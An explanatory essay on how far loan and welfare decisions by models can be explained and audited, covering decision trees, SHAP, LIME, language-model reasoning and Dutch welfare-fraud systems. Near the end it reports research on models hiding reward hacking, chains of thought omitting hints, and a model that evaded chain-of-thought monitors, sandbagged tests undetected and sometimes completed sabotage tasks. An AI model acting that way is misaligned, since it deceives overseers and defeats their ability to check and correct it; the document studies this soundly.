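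A computer can easily run a small network 2.4 million times, so this applicant could get her answer. But allowing up to ten changes raises the number of cases to about 13.4 billion, and allowing five changes among 500 inputs raises it to about 258 billion. Some methods avoid trying every case, but if the question is NP-complete, probably none of them is fast for every network.

Networks can be this difficult because ReLU units can perform logical operations. A unit that adds two yes/no inputs (1 or 0) and subtracts 1 performs "and", because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. A unit that subtracts its input from 1 performs "not". As Barceló and colleagues show, a network can therefore represent any logical formula, and finding which inputs lead to approval can be as hard as solving the formula.

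The row about checking matters most if the case goes to court. Suppose the bank claims that late payments and high repayments were enough to refuse the applicant, whatever her postcode. An expert can quickly confirm or refute the claim if the model is a tree. With a large network, one counterexample would refute it, but confirming it might take far too long.

These results concern the worst case, and the networks that banks train may be much easier to analyse. Which type of model is easiest to analyse also depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. Dropping irrelevant conditions from a path is easy, but a different set of conditions might be shorter still. Linear models are better than trees for finding the smallest reason but worse for counting.

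Barceló and colleagues do not claim to measure human understanding. They count a tree with a million leaves as tractable because the work grows manageably with the tree's size, though no person could read it. But their definition can distinguish between networks of different depths. Under some further assumptions, they prove that finding the smallest change to an input that would alter the output is easier for networks with six layers than for networks with 36.

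The smallest change may also be of no use to the applicant, because it might require her to be a 20-year-old who has worked for the same employer for 25 years. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) prove in *Hard to Explain* that when a second model screens out unrealistic cases like this, the difficulty of explaining a decision depends mainly on the screening model. Recognising realistic cases can be harder than the original task and may require a neural network, in which case even explaining a tree's decision can become NP-hard. If a tree can do the screening, a program can efficiently combine the two trees into one, which keeps the advantage over a neural network. A bank could perhaps do this screening with a few simple rules about age and employment, but screening images would be much harder.

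### Converting a network into a tree

If trees are easier to question, one solution might be to turn the network into a tree. This is possible for any network of ReLU units, and the resulting tree gives exactly the same outputs. For the three-input network, the tree asks whether unit A's total is above zero and then whether unit B's is. After that, the score is an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs. In the refused applicant's case A's total is above zero and B's is not, so her score is twice A's total:

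4 × late payments + 2 × high repayments + 2 × listed postcode − 2

Late payments contributed 4 points, the postcode contributed 2, and the constant subtracted 2. This explanation is faithful, and anyone who has the weights can check it.

In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present RENTT, a program that does this conversion. In their tests, the trees matched the networks' outputs apart from tiny rounding errors. The conversion is exact only if the graph of each hidden unit's response consists of straight lines, as it does for ReLU. The program has to approximate curved responses.

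An exact tree is rarely interpretable, however. Each question in an ordinary tree concerns one fact, but each question in an exact tree concerns a weighted sum of the inputs, which could involve 50 weights if there are 50 inputs. The number of possible branches also doubles with each hidden unit. For most of their data sets, Monke and colleagues used networks with 12 hidden units, which allow up to 4,096 combinations of active and inactive units. Their network for classifying forest cover had 96 hidden units, which allow about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations. They acknowledge that the trees are "too complex to understand".

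RENTT keeps the trees smaller by building only the branches that cases in the data actually reach. Monke and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that it could convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, using 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while an earlier program would need about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. But if a new applicant activates a combination of units that no earlier case did, the tree will have no path for her. RENTT needs the original network to add one, so the bank must keep the network as well as the tree.

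For an individual applicant, the weighted sum is more useful than the whole tree. Monke and colleagues calculate it exactly for each decision, and also use it to test after-the-fact explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. But each weighted sum applies only to people who activate the same units. If the refused applicant had no late payments, her current weighted sum would predict a score of 0, but the network would give −1. Unit A would become inactive and unit B active, and a listed postcode lowers the score for people with that combination.

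The contributions also depend on how the bank records its inputs. High repayments contributed nothing to the applicant's score because her answer to that question was no. The bank could have asked instead whether repayments were a third of income or less, and adjusted the weights so that every applicant kept the same score. Her low repayments would then contribute −2. Both versions describe the model accurately, but she would learn only from the second that her modest repayments had helped her. With 50 inputs she might receive 50 such numbers, and Monke and colleagues did not test whether people find them useful.

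Conversion can help the bank even if no one reads the tree. Monke and colleagues found that some of their networks reduced to a single weighted sum for all the data, which suggested that the networks were more complicated than the task required. A bank that found this could switch to a linear scoring system and lose little or no accuracy. The tree also records how many training cases reached each branch. If only three past borrowers had activated the same units as the applicant, the network's decision about her might be less reliable.

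### Looking for concepts in language models

Language models are far too large for this kind of conversion, so researchers look instead for concepts inside them that a person would recognise. At each step, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite this list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.

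*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) applied this method to simulated mortgage decisions by language models. The researchers first altered the models' internal states, a technique known as steering, and found that information about applicants' demographic group affected the credit decisions. They then searched the dictionary for features whose activity differed between black and white applicants after allowing for credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They found none that represented race. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, so an auditor who relied on the dictionary alone could have missed it.

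A list of features would not show how the model reached a decision. Circuit tracing estimates how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and presents the results in a diagram called an attribution graph. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, these graphs can show which features caused a given output in a given context. Of these methods, circuit tracing therefore comes closest to giving a reason for a single decision. But the graphs depend on the dictionary of features, so if race is spread across many features, an attribution graph may have no part labelled "race".

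The Anthropic paper from July 2026, introduced for general readers in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), presents the Jacobian lens, a method that needs fewer resources. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes to the internal state affect the words the model later produces, and averaged the results across a thousand texts. They can then take the internal state at any point and list the words it is most likely to lead to, whether or not the model writes them. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but "nine" appeared on the lists for some layers and "seven" on the lists for later layers.

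The researchers could also change the model's answers by changing these concepts. When they told the model to think of a sport, it answered "Soccer". After they swapped the part of its internal state associated with "Soccer" for the part associated with "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers compare these concepts to a "global workspace", which in one theory of the human mind is a small store of information that many brain processes can use.

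The lens can help an auditor look for hidden tendencies in a model. The researchers tried it on a model that others had trained to exploit biases in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared on the lists even when the question had nothing to do with either. They never appeared for a comparison model without that training.

The method is less helpful for explaining why a particular applicant was refused. As the paper points out, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how the model relates them. If the list for a mortgage application contained "postcode", "late" and "risk", a reader could not tell whether the postcode had counted against the applicant or made no difference. The standard lens also covers only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.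 Some lists make no sense even to the researchers.

The absence of a word from the lists is even weaker evidence. In another experiment, the model had to predict the next word of a passage set in the past. It chose the correct tense, but "past" did not appear on the lists unless the researchers had asked when the events took place. The model was using information that the lens did not pick up. Race or postcode could likewise affect a loan decision without appearing on a list, so their absence would not clear the bank.

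An expert could go further by removing the concept "postcode" from the model's internal state while it processed the applicant's case. If the refusal then became an approval, that would be evidence that postcode influenced her own decision. A second expert could repeat the test, but both would need full access to the model and would have to show that they had removed the whole concept and nothing else. Even then, the applicant could not check the reason for her refusal herself, as she could by following the path through a decision tree. For now, a bank that wants to use a neural network and give applicants reasons they can check would do better with a small ReLU network, because an applicant's expert can confirm its exact weighted sum with a calculator.

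## Explanations produced after the fact

A bank that prefers a large neural network to a small one can still send refused applicants an after-the-fact explanation. Several methods produce such explanations, and each explains something different about the model. The bank's three-input network is small enough to show how much the explanations can differ. The refused applicant had late payments, low repayments and a listed postcode, and scored 4. With an unlisted postcode, the same applicant would have got the loan.

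### Simple models and shares of the score

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates how a black box behaves for people similar to the applicant. It makes up variations on her case, runs the black box on each one and fits a simple model to the results, counting the variations closest to her case more heavily. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of the inputs, and its weights are the explanation.

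Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the program uses only the applicant and the three people who differ from her in one answer. This weighted sum fits all four scores exactly:

5 × late payments + 1 × high repayments + 2 × listed postcode − 3

The weighted sum is less accurate for applicants who differ more from this one. Someone who answers no to all three questions gets −3 from the weighted sum but 0 from the network. If the program fitted a weighted sum to all eight possible applicants and treated them equally, the weight on postcode would fall from 2 to 0.75. Whoever runs LIME has to decide how far from the applicant to look, and that decision changes the explanation.

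SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the applicant's score among her inputs. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing out what a group of people earn together. The method needs something to compare her with. Take a borrower who has no late payments, low repayments and an unlisted postcode, and who scores 0. The applicant differs from this borrower in two inputs and scores 4 points more. The Shapley calculation changes the two inputs one at a time, in both possible orders:

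| Order | Effect of late payments | Effect of listed postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 0 to 2: +2 | 2 to 4: +2 |
| Postcode first | −1 to 4: +5 | 0 to −1: −1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The two averages add up to the 4 points. In practice, SHAP programs average over many comparison cases, often from the training data, and estimate the result when there are too many inputs to try every combination.

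A share of 0.5 out of 4 suggests that the applicant's postcode hardly mattered, yet a different postcode alone would have got her the loan. The arithmetic is correct. The postcode lowers the score of someone without late payments, and the average includes that effect even though it doesn't apply to her. The comparison matters too. If the other borrower also lived in a listed postcode, late payments would get all the credit and postcode none:

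| Method | Late payments | Listed postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weighted sum for her combination of units | 4 | 2 |
| Simple model fitted to the nearest cases | 5 | 2 |
| Simple model fitted to all eight cases | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| Shapley, compared with an unlisted postcode | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley, compared with a listed postcode | 5 | 0 |

Each row is a correct answer to a question about the same refusal. An applicant who received only one row, under the heading "reasons for our decision", could not tell which question it answered.

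### Counterfactuals and heat maps

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have altered the outcome, ideally the smallest one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 that organisations give people such explanations, partly with European data-protection law in mind. The refused applicant could learn that the bank would have approved her loan if she had lived in an unlisted postcode. Anyone with access to the network can check this by running it once with the changed postcode. Proving that no smaller change would have worked can be much harder.

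The applicant would also have got the loan if she had made no late payments. Both counterfactuals are true, but she cannot infer either from the other, and she may care a great deal about which one the bank sends. A counterfactual also describes the model only as it was when the bank refused her. If she spends a year paying on time, the bank may have retrained the network by then.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map (or saliency map), which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the network's output. It doesn't show how the network used those parts. In an example from Rudin, a photograph's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Heat maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the label. Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which makes it look more informative than it is.

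### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks that organisations should not rely on explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Her argument has five steps:

1. An explanation, as most researchers use the word, is a separate model that should reproduce most of the black box's behaviour.
2. If it reproduced the black box perfectly, it could replace the black box, which would then have been interpretable all along.
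3. Any explanation of a real black box must therefore be wrong somewhere.
4. If people can't tell where it is wrong, they can't trust it in a particular case, and so can't trust the black box either.
5. High-stakes decisions therefore call for interpretable models, which supply their own faithful explanations.

Step 2 needs a small correction, because a perfect copy of a network need not be interpretable. The trees that Monke and colleagues made from networks are exact but usually unreadable. The step holds if the explanation must be both perfect and readable. Rudin presumably means this, since a bank that had such a copy could simply use it.

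To support step 4, Rudin points out that an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. But the bank can catch these errors by running both models on the applicant's case and discarding the explanation if they disagree. A better argument for step 4 is that an explanation model can give the right output for the wrong reason, which is much harder to detect. Rudin believes this happened when the news organisation ProPublica built a model of COMPAS scores that used race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

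Step 1 is the weakest, because many explanations are not copies of the model. The counterfactual about the applicant's postcode makes a single claim, which is exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the network. Rudin comes close to accepting this when she suggests renaming most explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since a summary can be accurate without being complete.

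*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a related view from the philosopher Fleisher, that an idealised account of a model, which keeps the important causes and drops the rest, may be enough for meaningful understanding. This goes further than the point about counterfactuals, because somebody has to judge which causes are important. If the bank's account left out postcode as a minor factor, it would omit the one fact that could have got the applicant her loan without a better payment record.

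How much a partial explanation helps depends on what people need to know. The applicant may only want to know whether the bank would have lent to her at another address, which takes one run of the model to find out. An auditor who wants to know whether postcode is a proxy for race across all applicants needs many runs. A judge may need to adjust a risk score for something that wasn't an input to the model, such as the unusual cruelty of a crime. Rudin points out that this is very difficult with a black box, and a list of counterfactuals about the existing inputs wouldn't help much.

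Her argument therefore shows that no readable explanation can do everything an interpretable model does, though some statements about a black box may still be trustworthy. Where an interpretable model is equally accurate, as in Broward County, her advice still makes sense, because people can use a small tree to answer questions that nobody thought to ask when the bank wrote its refusal letter.

### Explanations that disagree

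People who use these methods at work often get conflicting results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards refusal and another counted it towards approval.

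Krishna and colleagues compared six methods for explaining a model's predictions, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German credit records, which have 20 inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where each word is an input. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement). Two other methods, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001 with each other.

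Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, since they may measure different things, as they do for the refused applicant. But users rarely choose a method by what it measures. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that people can manipulate explanations to hide what a model relies on.

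One proposed remedy is to train the model so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that the developer can adjust. This would leave the bank with fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree without being faithful to the model, and both can give the applicant a poor idea of what would have changed the decision.

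### What a share of the score cannot show

An applicant who learns that her income contributed −3 to her risk score will probably conclude that a higher income would lower it further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that she can't generally draw this conclusion from SHAP. The theorem covers every method with two properties: the inputs' contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the comparison cases, and if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a comparison case to the actual one.

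The proof relies on the comparison cases. Suppose the applicant earns £30,000 and many of the comparison cases earn more than £60,000. Changing how the model treats incomes above £60,000 changes the share SHAP gives her income, even if the model's behaviour between £25,000 and £35,000 stays the same. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any share and any behaviour near the applicant, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. Someone who sees only the share therefore can't tell whether a slightly higher income would help or hurt the applicant. In the worst case, their rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 100%, which they could also achieve by tossing a coin.

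A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. On simple tables, LIME and the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in one input, sometimes did better. On images, every method performed close to chance. But the image test covered individual pixels, and people usually read heat maps by region, so it may understate how useful the maps are.

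The same work supports the reply to Rudin. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, as many times as necessary. Although this is less elegant than computing a Shapley value, a bank could use it to show an applicant how income affects her score, by running the network with her income at £31,000, £32,000 and so on.

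*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. This is because models that are about equally accurate, known as a Rashomon set, can rely on different inputs. If income and savings rise together, for example, one model may rely mainly on income and another mainly on savings. When the bank replaces one model with the other, the ranking must change, misdescribe one of the models or leave income and savings unranked. An applicant who applies again after the bank retrains its network could therefore get a different main reason, even if nothing about her has changed and both explanations are faithful.

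### Reasons that language models write

A language model can generate reasons for a decision, either as step-by-step reasoning before it answers, known as a chain of thought, or as an explanation in the answer itself. Both can read like something a careful loan officer would write, but they may not match the calculation behind the decision. Barez and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found that the network combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one.

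Barez and colleagues set four criteria for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. Soundness is an odd criterion, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound, and they concede that it is not a strict requirement. They also used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025. It labeled 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as relying on the stated reasoning to be a true account of how a model worked.

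Researchers often test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) later tested 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

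These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's overall figure was 69.7% when one language model classified the texts and 82.6% when a keyword search and a panel of three other models classified them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result, and Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgement. When a hint had changed their answer, the models mentioned it in 79.4% of cases if it was a supposedly stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% if it was a claim about their own previous answer.

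A loan applicant may learn less than these figures suggest, because a bank would probably send her the final answer without the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of cases where a hint had changed the answer, the hint appeared only in the reasoning. In another 11.8%, it appeared in neither the reasoning nor the answer. An auditor with access to the full reasoning would therefore catch many influences that the applicant could not.

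Planted hints are a special case, and a model might explain ordinary decisions better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make predictions about people, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 or would soon leave their job, and to explain each one. Other language models then tried to predict what the first model would say about a similar person, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

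(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, for example, the result is 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decided. The explanations were also more useful than those other models wrote for the same answers.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, however, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. On the income task, though, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. This suggests that the models were having trouble describing complicated judgements rather than concealing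 prejudice. Mayne and colleagues used language models as the observers, so the results may not apply to applicants or loan officers.

A stated reason can also be wrong about the facts of the case. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small language models choose among possible answers to quiz questions, with a short profile of each answer, and say what was missing from one they rejected. In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A job applicant whom a model rejects for lacking a qualification therefore has reason to check whether her CV listed it. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one group of models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not hold up in a second group.

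Running the model again with a changed input works for language models too, but one run is not enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same input can produce different answers and explanations from one run to the next. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In 26 of 30 responses to one prompt, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a piece of code did. After the researchers gave two of the code's parameters neutral names, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had been misleading it. A bank could test the influence of a postcode in the same way, but it would learn how often the postcode changes the result, not whether it did so on the day of the refusal.

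Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether reading a model's internal activity would help another model predict the effect of such changes. None of the three tools they tried, which included sparse autoencoders, did better than reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant input and the resulting behaviour. But one tool describes internal activity in plain English, and its descriptions included the causal link between the two in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. The researchers did not let the tools alter the model's internal state, so the result is not evidence against methods that remove a concept and check whether the decision changes.

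Stated reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it was harder to detect what the model was doing, especially misbehaviour, by reading its chain of thought. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

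OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The tests did not measure how well Astra would explain a refused loan. But an auditor can't assume that faithfulness rates from older models apply to Astra, and OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

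## Finding discrimination and error by audit

An auditor can examine the bank's mortgage model by inspection, which means reading the model, or by result testing, which means feeding it cases or studying its past decisions.

### The mortgage model under both audits

Suppose the bank uses the small tree from the opening example. The tree checks postcodes only for applicants whose income is no more than four times the yearly repayments, and it refuses those of them who have lived in a listed postcode.

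An auditor who cannot see the tree sends the bank 100 pairs of made-up applications. The applications in each pair differ only in address. One address is in a poor district, which happens to be on the list, and the other is elsewhere. In the 60 pairs with higher earners, both applications get the same answer. In the remaining 40, the bank refuses the applicant from the poor district and approves the other. Since nothing else differed, the address must have caused the different decisions.

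However, the figure of 40 in 100 describes the auditor's invented applicants, not the bank's real ones. If she had made them all higher earners, she would have found no difference and might have cleared the bank. She also doesn't know how the bank's model uses the address, or why the address matters for some applicants and not others.

An auditor can learn all of that by reading the tree for a minute. But the tree doesn't show applicants' race or how many people it affects, so she needs the bank's records to find out how the postcode question affects each racial group. Suppose the records cover 1,000 black and 1,000 white applicants. Among the black applicants, 300 are lower earners, and 200 of those have lived in a listed postcode. Among the white applicants, the numbers are 150 and 30. The bank therefore refuses 20% of black applicants and 3% of white ones because of this question. In a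 city where both groups had similar incomes and lived in the same districts, the question would affect them equally.

Neither audit can show whether the people refused would have repaid, because the bank never lent to them. To find out, the bank would have to approve some of them or look for older loans to people from the same districts.

### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as good news

Past records can also make a dangerous rule look correct. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) popularised the best-known example, an earlier study in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The plan, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, was to treat low-risk patients without admitting them to hospital. One program produced readable rules, one of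 which assigned a lower risk to patients with a history of asthma.

The pattern in the data was real. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) explains that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, and that doctors consider them very high risk and often send them to intensive care. This treatment brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their death rate.

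Comparing the model's predictions with the records would not have exposed the problem, because asthmatic patients in the records did die less often. An auditor could have found it by testing paired cases that differed only in asthma, but only if somebody already suspected asthma. A doctor reading the rules needed only enough medical knowledge to see that the asthma rule was dangerous.

The neural networks in the study were the most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky for real patients and used a simpler statistical model. Caruana thinks the networks had "probably" learned the asthma pattern too, but he could not be sure because nobody could interpret them.

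The rule was acceptable for some purposes. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana shows a readable model of pneumonia risk that also predicts lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. He considers it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An auditor therefore has to know how the deployer will use a model.

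### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caruana's model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model. Amsterdam chose the same type for Smart Check, a system for screening welfare applications. Caseworkers were already sending suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. In more than half of these investigations, the city found nothing wrong. It hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people and find a higher proportion of real errors.

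According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets and whether they had received benefits before. To make the model fair, the city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Someone reading the model would have found nothing as suspicious as the mortgage tree's use of addresses.

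The city then ran the model on about a year of past applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained totals for different groups and calculated four measures of fairness for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
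| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged anyway (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model appears to have been unfair to non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures and to Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate. A better model could not have removed this conflict entirely. The figures imply that about 53 of every 100 Dutch applications needed no investigation, compared with about 40 of every 100 non-Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged a quarter of these in each group, the false positive rates would have been equal, but it would have wrongly flagged about 13 of every 100 Dutch applications and 10 of every 100 non-Dutch ones. As long as the groups differ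 in this way, no model that wrongly flags anyone can equalise both the false positive rate and the false positive share.

The city chose to measure the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be investigated needlessly, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

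To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, cases that had deserved investigation counted for less and the rest counted for more. The city did the reverse for Western applicants. In the next test, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In *Researchworthiness*, a listing in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than its existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had also widened the gap in false discovery rates and the gap between parents and other applicants.

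In a 2023 pilot with nearly 1,600 real applications, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the first test's results. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better than they were at identifying applications that deserved investigation.

Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably overestimated how common problems were. Raising the score needed to flag someone would have helped with that. The reversal of the bias had no simple explanation, even though the model was readable.

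In November 2023, the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Smart Check had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as the Pulitzer Center article points out.

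Inspection contributed little to the decision to stop, since the figures that embarrassed the city came from testing results.

### What outsiders needed in Rotterdam

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model added up the results of 500 decision trees, which made it too complex to read. Between 2017 and 2021, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the model's scores and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. It suspended the model in 2021 after a critical outside review.

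Journalists at Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries to obtain such a model and examine it. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code, and getting everything they needed took nearly two years. The city eventually handed over the code, a list of the 315 inputs and the trained model. It refused to release the training data, but had accidentally left real records, without names, in the code of a web page of charts.

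The journalists could then run the model themselves. They made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the high-risk group. In the original records, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's because other inputs partly offset the effect of gender. When gender was the only difference, the gap was almost 0.02.

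Parenthood showed the opposite pattern. Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers, but changing parenthood alone produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference came from inputs that tend to go with having children. The language inputs had a larger effect. People who struggled with Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to score as high-risk as people who spoke it well. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

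No one could follow 500 trees, but reading the inputs and the data still revealed flaws. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes a field for caseworkers' comments that the system converted to 1 if it contained any text and 0 if it was empty, so praise and criticism had the same effect on a person's score. Age mattered more than any other input, and being young raised the score, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample.

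The city withheld which people in the data had broken the rules, so the journalists could show whom the model was more likely to flag but not whether those flags were more often wrong. Amsterdam could not legally release individual records either, but it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust Amsterdam's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results. Without those totals, they could not have learned Smart Check's error rates, even by reading every curve in the model.

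### Whether people notice bias

The journalists had technical skills and months to work. Two recent studies looked at what people without these advantages notice when software does the analysis for them.

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard that scores the fairness of a program for matching people with job vacancies. They tested it on 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers, using 10,000 invented candidates with biases planted in the data. Each participant chose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and named the group that fared worst. Forty-two of the 70 participants answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong.

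Success depended on how long people spent on the task, not on how well they understood the fairness measures. After using the dashboard, participants had a median score of only 43% on a test of understanding. People already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the tool better, but this confidence predicted their scores poorly. The human-resources employees did no better than the job seekers. When Verheyden and colleagues asked what else might have influenced the bias, only ten participants used the page designed to answer that question. Someone who can identify the worst-treated group may therefore be unable to explain why it fares badly, or to say which measure of fairness a city like Amsterdam should choose.

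In the other study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, most of them not experts, loan recommendations with visual explanations of each one from tools such as LIME and SHAP. The model favoured men in most of the surveys. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, mainly because they noticed more bias.

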